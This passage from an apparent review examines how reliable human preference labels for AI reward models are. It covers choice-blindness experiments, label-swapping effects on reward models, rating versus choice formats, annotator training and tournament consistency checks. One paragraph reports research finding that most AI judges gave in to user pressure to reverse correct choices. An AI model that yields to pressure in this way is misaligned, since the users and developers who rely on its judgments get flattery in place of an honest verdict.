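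| Annotator | Stable? | Depends on format? | Agreement within a format | Agreement between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours a correct response over a false one | Yes | No | 100% | 100% |
| Always chooses A, always rates B higher | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Favours A 60% of the time in both formats | No | No | 52% | 52% |
| Favours A in 70% of choices and 30% of ratings | No | Yes | 58% | 42% |

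The second annotator could be the one in the worked example, whose weights are fixed within each format but differ between formats. This person would give the same answers on any retest in the same format, so high test-retest agreement doesn't rule out construction. The third annotator wavers between two similar responses but isn't affected by the format, so low agreement doesn't prove construction either.

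Comparing the last two columns reveals the effect of the format. If someone favours A with probability *p* in choices and *q* in ratings, average agreement within the two formats exceeds agreement between them by:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2\big] - \big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

For the fourth annotator, this is 0.4², or 16 percentage points. Squaring makes small effects hard to detect this way. If the format moves the probability by 10 points, the gap in agreement is only 1 point. When the effect has a predictable direction, such as when choices favour the more accurate response, it is more efficient to compare how often that response wins in each format, because the same effect shows up as 10 points.

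Agreement between formats is uninformative without a measure of how consistently people answer within each format. For example, the mismatch between ratings and rankings in PRISM-X could have come from the difference in format or from random variation in people's answers. Asking participants to repeat some ratings and some rankings would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Neither comparison would reveal that annotators understand the question differently. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. To find this out, a developer would have to ask annotators how they understood the word.

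## Failing to notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness is failing to notice that the option presented as your choice is not the one you chose. Psychologists first demonstrated it with a card trick and pairs of faces, and Wu has since found it in people who compare AI responses. Wu takes this as evidence that preference labels don't reflect stable preferences, but someone who doesn't notice a swap can still make the same choice when asked again.

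### Faces, jam and moral opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. After the researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at once, and at most 26% if everything they said in a later interview counts. Even those who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% at once.

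Participants explained the swapped choices as confidently, and in as much detail, as the choices they had made. Some must have invented their reasons afterwards, because they mentioned a feature that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn.

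People also give false reasons when nobody has tricked them. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before a second taste or smell. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

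People can also miss reversals of their own stated moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email now appeared to agree that it should be permitted to. When participants read their answers aloud, they spontaneously noticed 33.8% of the reversals of general principles and 48.6% of those on current issues. Most participants (69%) missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but even those at the ends of the scale missed 31.4% of reversals.

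### Swapping AI responses

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, participants saw a page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to write a reason for choosing it. Four of these ten pages showed the response they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other response, so participants could detect the swap only by remembering what they had just read.

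Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). The interval treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. Eleven of the 50 participants made all 18 detections.

AI models then sorted the written reasons by the response they described, with some checking by hand:

| What the reason referred to | Swaps | Share | Example |
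|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only this response contained |
| The response swapped in | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither one in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Only the 42 reasons in the third row clearly show people defending a response they had rejected. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. Wu then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

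The 69 reasons in the second row are harder to interpret. These participants described the response they had chosen while looking at the other one. They may have written from memory without reading the page, or noticed the swap and said nothing. Either way, they hadn't adopted the swapped response as their own choice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the displayed response was the wrong one, so criticism of it didn't count.

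The 91% may also be specific to this page design. Wu notes that professional annotation software often keeps both responses in view, which would make a swap easier to notice. Still, the justifications written after undetected swaps were indistinguishable from the others in length and timing, so a developer doing quality control can't assume that a fluent explanation confirms a label.

### Noticing without saying so

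Nine participants who never objected during Wu's task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. With the 11 who did object, that makes 20 participants, or 40%, who showed some awareness of it.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people notice more swaps than they report. The researchers had 41 people choose between colour photographs and 23 others choose between grey faces, and swapped eight choices per person. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants reported 56.4% of the photograph swaps and 59.8% of the face swaps at once. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick, showed everyone all the pairs and asked which choices had been swapped.

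Participants picked out 115 of the 138 photograph swaps they had not clearly reported at the time (83%), but only 20 of 68 such face swaps (29%). Guessing can't explain the photograph result, because participants wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswapped pairs (9% for faces). Their pupils also widened after unreported swaps in both experiments. Nine of the ten people in the photograph experiment who reported nothing during the task later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

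This is strong evidence that people often noticed swapped photographs and kept quiet. It is weaker for faces, which are closer to the original experiment. Pupils can react to a mismatch that the person isn't aware of, and Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that people may work out afterwards which choices were swapped rather than remember noticing. Among participants in the 2005 face experiment who reported noticing nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap, and many were surprised to learn of the trick. It seems unlikely that most of them were pretending. But Johansson and colleagues asked only those who admitted a suspicion to pick out the swapped faces, so anyone who kept quiet was counted as having noticed nothing.

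Nobody has run the same memory test with AI responses. Text responses often differ in content as much as photographs do, which should make swaps easier to notice. But an online worker who suspects an error has no experimenter in the room to tell, and may prefer to finish the task. So the 91% is best read as the share of swaps participants didn't report, which could be much higher than the share they didn't notice.

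### Would they choose differently if asked again?

Missing a swap is a separate failure from changing an answer when asked again. An annotator who always prefers the more accurate response might forget its wording and accept the other response as their choice on the next page, yet choose the accurate one again a month later. An annotator who chose by coin flip but remembered every choice would detect every swap, yet repeat only about half of their choices if asked again. Wu didn't show any pair twice and left test-retest stability to future work.

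In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked 40 people to choose the face they preferred in each pair, swapped three of each person's choices, and had them choose from all the pairs again later in the session. Participants detected a third of the 120 swaps, even counting those they mentioned only at the end.

| First choice | Same face chosen the second time |
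|---|---|
| Not swapped | 93.3% |
| Swapped | 56.6% |
| Swapped and detected | 82.5% |
| Swapped and undetected | 43.8% |

The first row suggests that people can miss swaps even when their preferences are stable. The same participants who missed most of the swaps changed only about 8 of 120 unswapped choices. If they would also have changed 8 of the swapped choices without a swap, and all 8 were among the 80 undetected swaps, they would still have repeated the other 72 (90%). This may overstate how stable the preferences were, since the second choice came soon after the first and participants had explained and rated the faces in between.

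The other rows show that a swap can change what people choose later. Participants were 37 percentage points less likely to repeat a choice after a swap, counting detected and undetected swaps together. They also rated every face on its own at the end. After a swap, the originally chosen faces scored on average only 0.2 points higher than the rejected ones on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.2 points otherwise. This suggests that participants weren't only trying to be consistent with what they thought they had chosen, and it supports the claim that answering can create a preference, at least for the length of a session. Grassi and colleagues think such effects come from people knowingly changing their minds and then forgetting their first choice.

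The swap therefore caused much of the later instability in this experiment. Ordinary annotators don't experience such swaps, so the 56.6% doesn't estimate how often they would repeat a label. The memory study's 68% agreement after three days is a more relevant estimate, although its sample was small.

A missed swap may be slight evidence that a preference was weak. In both experiments by Grassi and colleagues, participants reported more swaps when they had been more confident in their choices. But when people miss nearly all swaps, a miss is little help in judging any particular choice. Suppose 30% of choices are unstable and people miss every swap of those choices. If they miss 91% of all swaps, unstable choices account for 33% of the misses (0.30 / 0.91), barely more than their 30% share of all choices.

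Objecting to an outcome isn't a reliable sign of preferring the alternative either. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if an incorrect action had led to them. They seem to have checked their actions rather than the outcomes.

AI judges can also notice a swapped choice yet be inconsistent in their verdicts. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the other response, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, though their earlier answer was still in the conversation. But when a user pressed models to reconsider a correctly reported choice, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three AI judges repeatedly on identical comparisons of chatbot conversations, and the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all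 three runs only 61.3% of the time.

### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much wrong labels affect training by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and measured the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one on new pairs. According to a fitted curve, swapping 16.3% of labels halves the margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halves it for the larger.

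Accuracy hardly changed when few labels were swapped. The smaller model's accuracy at picking the chosen response fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this pattern. If annotators prefer response A 80% of the time and a random 20% of labels are then swapped, A wins in 68% of the labels:

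$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

The fitted score difference falls by nearly half, from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't change in this example. By the formula, the score difference for such a pair halves when about 22% of labels are flipped, which is between Wu's two results. A halved score difference therefore doesn't mean that the reward model ranks responses half as well.

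With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels, rising to 20.4% with 30% swapped. Two training runs on identical data would probably also disagree on some pairs. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The improvement over a random pick shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and it vanished with half of them swapped, as expected, because labels with a random half reversed contain no information about preferences. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks, so the results measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

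The damage was much greater when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Wu considers this especially worrying because choice blindness is most likely on close pairs. But the human experiment didn't measure how strongly participants preferred their choices. Indecision would also have a milder effect than the swaps, because an annotator who chooses at random on close pairs gets about half of them backwards, while Wu reversed every one.

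The 91% measures how people respond to a swap, and the 16.3% and 32.6% measure how sensitive two small models are to added errors. None of these percentages estimates how much real preference data is wrong. In ordinary annotation, the software records the choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards.

The original data already contains errors. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF and infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise, which looks low. If each comparison had one right answer and both groups missed it independently and equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. The rate would be lower if some of the disagreement reflects different tastes.

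The experiments apply more directly to software errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only when they inspected the data months after its release.

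## Binary choices, ratings and the wording of the task

Even when a label records the choice that the annotator really made, the format of the question limits what it can show. Suppose someone reads two responses to a medical question, finds both mediocre and thinks A is slightly better than B. Four common formats might record this as follows:

| Format | Possible record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
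| Forced binary choice | A | The difference is small and both responses are mediocre |
| Choice with a tie option | Tie | A is slightly better and both responses are mediocre |
| Each response rated alone, 1 to 7 | A: 4, B: 4 | A is slightly better |
| Both responses rated side by side, 1 to 100 | A: 48, B: 43 | The score each would get without the other on the screen |

A forced choice always produces a label, even from an annotator who sees no difference and clicks at random or out of habit. A tie option avoids this problem but loses some slight preferences, because some annotators will call a tie where others would pick a narrow winner.

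Developers then have to decide what to do with ties. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) dropped them because the usual training loss requires a winner. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) counted a tie as half a win for each side, which brings the two scores closer together. If an annotator picks A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time and a tie otherwise, dropping the ties gives odds of three to one and a fitted score difference of 1.10. Counting them as half-wins gives A 60% of the wins and a difference of only 0.41.

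"Don't know" answers should be treated differently from ties. An annotator who can't tell which of two proofs is correct hasn't judged them equally good, so giving each proof half a win would misrecord their answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let annotators answer "can't tell" and left those answers out.

### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people see one option at a time, and joint evaluation when they see the options together. In 1996 Christopher Hsee showed that preferences can reverse between the two. In one example, he used two second-hand dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. A torn cover is plainly a defect even when seen alone,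 but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, so the number means little without a comparison.

Completeness may work the same way in AI responses. An answer that lists three side effects of a medicine looks complete until the reader sees one that lists six, but readers can notice a rude tone or a spelling mistake without a comparison. If so, people would give more weight to omissions when they judge responses side by side, and more weight to tone and polish when they rate them separately. This differs from contingent weighting, the effect of asking for a different kind of answer, because people could give ratings in both cases and only the number of responses shown would change.

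Neither separate ratings nor binary choices are always more valid. Users normally see one response, so separate ratings may better predict how satisfied they will be. But a response that leaves out a side effect can still harm a user who doesn't notice the omission.

Bansal and colleagues collected 1 to 7 ratings of two AI responses judged together and compared them with ratings of each response alone. The preferences implied by the two sets of ratings differed on 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers suggest that annotators attend to different qualities in the two settings, but neither setting was repeated, so the 58% also includes an unknown amount of random variation.

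### Do ratings and choices contradict each other?

In their main experiment, Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early open model. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared them in pairs and could mark a tie. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers.

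| Result of ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The researchers describe this as disagreement on about 60% of comparisons, but most of these disagreements involve a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

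The ratings and choices also came from different people, and people disagree even within one format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the combined choices of the other three, giving half credit when only one side was a tie, and got an agreement score of 62.7%. The same scoring gives 63.1% for ratings against choices (40.6% full agreement, plus half of the 45.0% where only one side was a tie). By this measure, changing the format made no more difference than changing the annotator. Format may still have some effect, because the comparison between formats combined three answers on each side, which should raise its score slightly. Both scores are low, since unrelated ratings and choices would score about 56%, given how many ties each format produced.

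GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI model, judged 42,000 pairs of responses in both formats. It was inconsistent on 58% of them, although it reversed its preference on only 8.9%. Disagreement between people can't explain these results, because the same model made both judgments. Position effects may account for some of its ties, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses.

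The format also affected a later comparison of trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 new responses from Alpaca. When people chose between these picks and answers from an older OpenAI model, the picks of the model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and those of the model trained on ratings 39.2%, compared with 33.9% for a random pick. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on choices improved on a random pick by 4.3 points and the model trained on ratings by 5. Training on choices therefore looked clearly better when people evaluated the answers by direct choice, but the two methods looked almost the same when people gave ratings.

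A better test of format has the same people both rate responses and choose between them. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and gave them 720 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. Each person judged 40 pairs, once by rating each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better response or neither. Two people judged each pair.

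People agreed with each other about as much when rating responses as when choosing between them. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices that included how much better the chosen response was. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices. They found no evidence that paired judgments are of higher quality, though this is a common reason for collecting them.

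Dsouza and Kovatchev also suggest that ratings and choices may measure different things, because the same person's ratings and choices agreed on only 60% of pairs. They gave opposite winners on 12%, and the other mismatches involved a tie. But agreement between one person's ratings and choices (kappa 0.50) was higher than agreement between two people using the same format. Nobody repeated a format, so random variation could explain much of the mismatch. The most disputed pairs also differed between formats, but two annotators per pair are too few to identify disputed pairs reliably.

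Experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The study had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. The experts scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared paintings in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons and ratings into rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, which correspond to average rank correlations between two experts of about 0.74 and 0.62.

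### Why the results are compatible

The studies measured different kinds of agreement. Bansal and colleagues checked whether two formats favoured the same response in a single pair, and Dsouza and Kovatchev checked whether two people agreed more closely in one format than in the other. Zhao and colleagues compared complete rankings they had built from many judgments.

Each expert made 612 comparisons per dimension but gave only 50 ratings. Each painting therefore appeared in about 24 comparisons, so one careless answer hardly changed its rank. A careless rating could move a painting up or down a whole level, past about ten others if the experts used the five levels equally. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal, so the larger number of comparisons probably isn't the whole explanation. The five-point scale may also have been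 too coarse to separate similar paintings.

Zhao and colleagues turned the experts' ratings into rankings, which removed differences in how generously the experts scored, so those differences can't explain the gap in W. The experts were also specialists with named criteria, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined.

The study by Dsouza and Kovatchev is more relevant to a developer who collects one judgment per pair, and it gives little reason to expect choices to produce more reliable labels than ratings. The painting study supports using comparisons when the goal is a ranking and the budget allows many comparisons per item. Ratings are still useful in that case, because comparisons alone can't show whether the best painting in a category is excellent or just better than the others.

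### Order, speech and screen design

How people encounter a response can also change how good it seems. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned 94 people in the United States to read responses or hear a synthetic voice speak the same words. The study used 100 prompts from PRISM, with two responses each. Each participant judged 20 pairs, rating the two responses one after the other from 1 to 100, and about nine people rated each response in each condition.

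Participants rated the response they encountered second about 2.6 points higher, with no clear difference between reading and listening. This difference would rarely reverse a strong preference but could change a close one. When pairs appear side by side, separate ratings can help to show whether position affected the choice. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose response A in 43% of cases and B in 37%. The A responses were probably better, which could explain the gap without a bias towards the first response. When the annotators saw the responses singly, they gave the top rating to 23% of the A responses and only 16% of the B responses.

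Based on average ratings, readers and listeners in the speech study favoured the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Agreement between two groups of readers would be a natural baseline, but Broukhim and colleagues don't report it. The average ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. If the differences between paired responses were equally reliable, two groups using the same standard would pick the same winner about 78% of the time. The differences are probably less reliable, because prompts also differ in how highly people rate their responses, so the right baseline is probably lower.

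A separate analysis gives better evidence that the medium matters. Listening didn't shift preferences in one direction overall, but its effect varied between prompts by more than chance would explain under the statistical model, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The winning response changed on 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others. The researchers suggest that listeners may give different weight to how well a response follows from the earlier conversation.

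Listeners also rated responses closer together. When they picked a winner, the median gap between their ratings was 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. A developer who counted only gaps of at least 25 points as preferences would keep most of the readers' preferences but treat most of the listeners' as ties. Longer responses got higher ratings in both conditions, but the effect was somewhat weaker for listeners, who couldn't skim or see how long a response was.

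Changes to an annotation interface are hard to evaluate when annotators are used to the old one. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained annotators pick the best of five summaries on a familiar interface, then rank their favourites on a new one that let them highlight words. Each part used 500 documents. Average agreement on the top choice fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, although it recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The fall could reflect the harder task, the new interface or lack of practice. All six said highlighting was useful, but one never used it.

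### Moving people towards a chosen model

The formula behind a reward model assumes that people compare responses in a particular way. Developers usually try to find a formula that matches how people choose, but they can also train people to choose as the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this kind of training with a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move costs one point, each coin is worth one point and reaching the goal is worth 50. Participants learned these rules, watched pairs of short paths and said which they preferred.

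A path can score well in the short run without being a good decision. In an invented example, a vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, so it can finish with 40 points. On path A, the vehicle makes three moves, collects a coin and ends 11 moves from the goal. On path B, it makes three moves and ends seven away.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the path | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best possible points afterwards | 50 − 11 = 39 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
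| Best possible total | 37 | 40 |
| Shortfall from 40 | 3 | 0 |

The "partial return" model counts only the points earned during the path, so A comes out ahead by one point. The "regret" model counts the shortfall from the best possible play, so B comes out ahead by three. Under the logistic formula, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is about 73% with partial return and 5% with regret.

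Showing people the relevant numbers changed their choices, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. Some participants saw each path's partial return, others saw its regret and a control group saw neither, with about 40 people in each group. In both groups that saw numbers, choices moved towards the preference model based on those numbers. Developers couldn't use this method in practice, because they would already need to know the scores they are trying to learn.

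Training people to calculate either partial return or regret also worked, with ten people per condition. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved participants to a different game with a spaceship, training in partial return still had an effect but training in regret didn't. Regret is harder to calculate, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. The control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which also left less room for improvement.

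Changing only the wording had smaller effects, with nine people in each condition:

| Question | Intended model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None | Control |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small significant shift |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |

In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to consider where the vehicle ended up, including any luck in the tunnels. Instead, the only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores luck. So even carefully chosen wording can move people towards a model the researchers didn't intend. The significance tests also treat each choice as a separate observation, although each person made dozens, so the evidence from groups of nine or ten is weaker than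 it looks.

These models give different predictions for sequences of actions, but usually the same ones for a single chatbot response. The experiments are therefore most relevant to AI agents and long conversations, although wording probably affects other judgments too.

### Less error or manufactured agreement

Getting people's choices to fit a model more closely doesn't guarantee better training data. In the game, people who learned to use partial return followed that model more closely, but reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the true rewards from partial-return choices. Their other methods mostly improved the learned rewards. They could compare the reward functions because they knew the rules of the game and could check how well a vehicle would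 play using each one.

Instructions can make annotators agree more without changing what they prefer. Suppose half of the annotators put accuracy first and half put warmth first, and response A is more accurate while B is warmer. Two annotators drawn at random agree half the time. If the developer tells everyone to put accuracy first and they all comply, agreement rises to 100%. The instruction removes irrelevant variation if the developer wants to know which response is more accurate, but it hides a real disagreement if the developer wants to know which response users would like.

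Training annotators reduces error when it helps them answer a question whose correct answer doesn't depend on the training, such as whether a claim is true or a program runs. For questions of tone or values, higher agreement after training may show only that annotators followed instructions. A developer could have a second group judge the same pairs using a neutrally worded question. Any difference between the groups would show how much the labels depend on the instructions, but not which group's labels are better.

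Changing the wording of a task can change the question, so that different answers are both right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a poor decision. They suggest deliberately collecting judgments of both the outcome and the decision. Similarly, an assistant that guesses a diagnosis correctly without asking about symptoms reaches a good outcome by a bad method. A label is hard to interpret unless the developer records which question the annotator answered.

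### Stated priorities and rewarded features

Developers can also ask people directly what they value. PRISM participants stated their priorities before they rated any responses, and Chen and colleagues tested whether these priorities matched the ratings. The order of the questions shifted stated importance by at most 1.4 points on a 100-point scale.

Response length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest link with ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote the response. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusal language with ratings 2.1 points lower. Cautionary phrases had almost no association with ratings, even though participants had rated safety as important (80.5 out of 100 on average). These are associations,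 so longer responses may have been rated higher partly because they contained more useful detail.

Chen and colleagues got different results on whether people rewarded what they said they valued, depending on how they measured each attribute. They first used simple properties of the text, such as counts of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". By these measures, people who gave an attribute higher priority didn't reward it more, with an average effect of 0.00 points in a statistical model that included all the measures. They also estimated each attribute from how other participants perceived the AI model that wrote the response. With this measure, people who gave an attribute a priority one standard deviation higher rewarded it by an extra 0.85 points.

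The null result can't show that people don't know what they want, because the text measures were often poor. For example, responses with more numbers and capitalised words hardly seemed more factual to participants. The positive result is small but specific to the attribute, because it disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with perceptions of a different attribute. Averaging many people's perceptions may have helped simply by reducing noise. For most participants, those of the 21 models that seemed stronger on one attribute also tended to seem stronger on others, which makes it hard to separate, say, factuality from helpfulness. The researchers added the comparison between measures after writing their analysis plan, so it needs a new test.

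Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded longer answers less, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the survey's broad attributes didn't predict how much they rewarded length. A developer deciding how long answers should be would probably learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

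Even specific requests help only a little in predicting one person's choices. The researchers found lasting differences in how much people rewarded length, but estimates from half of a person's conversations barely predicted those from the other half, because most people had only about six conversations. A model fitted to everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of new response pairs correctly. Adding each person's written feedback raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

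## Tournaments and confidence ratings

Asking people what they value in general adds little to what their ratings already show, so a developer who wants better labels may gain more by collecting extra judgments about the responses themselves. Wu proposes two ways to do this. One is a tournament, where a single annotator compares several responses to the same prompt pair by pair, which can reveal contradictions. The other is to ask annotators how confident they are in each choice. Wu tested neither, and most of the evidence on them comes from AI judges or from other kinds of judgment.

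### Counting contradictions

If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three judgments. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, counted these circular triads to measure a judge's consistency. As *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) points out, every circle in a tournament contains a circle of three, so longer circles don't need a separate count.

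The number of circles depends only on how many comparisons each response wins. In a triad without a circle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with *a* wins therefore heads *a*(*a* − 1)/2 triads without a circle, one for each pair of responses it beats. Subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the circular ones:

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}, \qquad \zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}$$

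The coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 when there are no circles and 0 when there are as many as possible. The maximum number of circles is *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number of responses and *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the coefficient as a check because it needs no extra comparisons and no answer key.

For example, A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The four responses have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, and they form four triads. A beats both others in ABC, and B beats both others in BCD, so those two triads are not circular and *d* is 4 − 2, or 2. That is the maximum for four responses, so the coefficient is 0.

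Reversing one answer, D over A, would remove both circles and leave the ranking A, B, C, D. An annotator with a firm ranking who misclicked once could thus get the worst possible coefficient. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience. Slater proposed instead counting the fewest answers that would have to change to fit a ranking, which here is one out of six.

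If the same annotator had instead picked B over A by mistake, there would be no circle, because the answers would fit the ranking B, A, C, D. In general, one wrong answer about two responses *k* places apart in the ranking creates *k* − 1 circles. The check therefore misses errors on responses that are next to each other, which is probably where people make most of their errors.

### What the coefficient can't detect

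Someone who answers at random can easily avoid circles in a small tournament. Four responses make six comparisons, which can be answered in 64 ways, and 24 of those (37.5%) are consistent with a ranking.

| Responses | Comparisons | Most circles possible | Random answers with no circle | Average coefficient for random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 37.5% | 0.50 |
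| 5 | 10 | 5 | 11.7% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 2.2% | 0.38 |

Several small tournaments can replace a large one, but they take more comparisons. Four tournaments of four responses take 24 comparisons instead of 15, and random answers would produce no circles in any of them 2% of the time. The last column also shows why a developer shouldn't compare coefficients from tournaments of different sizes.

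An annotator who fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly will also produce some circles. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 94% of the time, and the three answers form a circle in 7.5% of cases. The two directions are equally likely, so occasional circles are consistent with the model, but circles that keep running the same way would be evidence against it.

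Such circles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains. Imagine an annotator who picks the more accurate response if the difference is at least two points, and otherwise picks the warmer one:

| | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 3 |
| Response B | 8 | 5 |
| Response C | 7 | 7 |

This annotator prefers B to A and C to B because the preferred response is warmer each time, but prefers A to C because A is two points more accurate. The rule never changes, so test-retest agreement would be 100% even though the coefficient would be 0. A reward model can't reproduce these preferences, because it would have to score B above A, C above B, and A above C, which is impossible. If it were trained equally on the three labels, it would give all three responses the same score.

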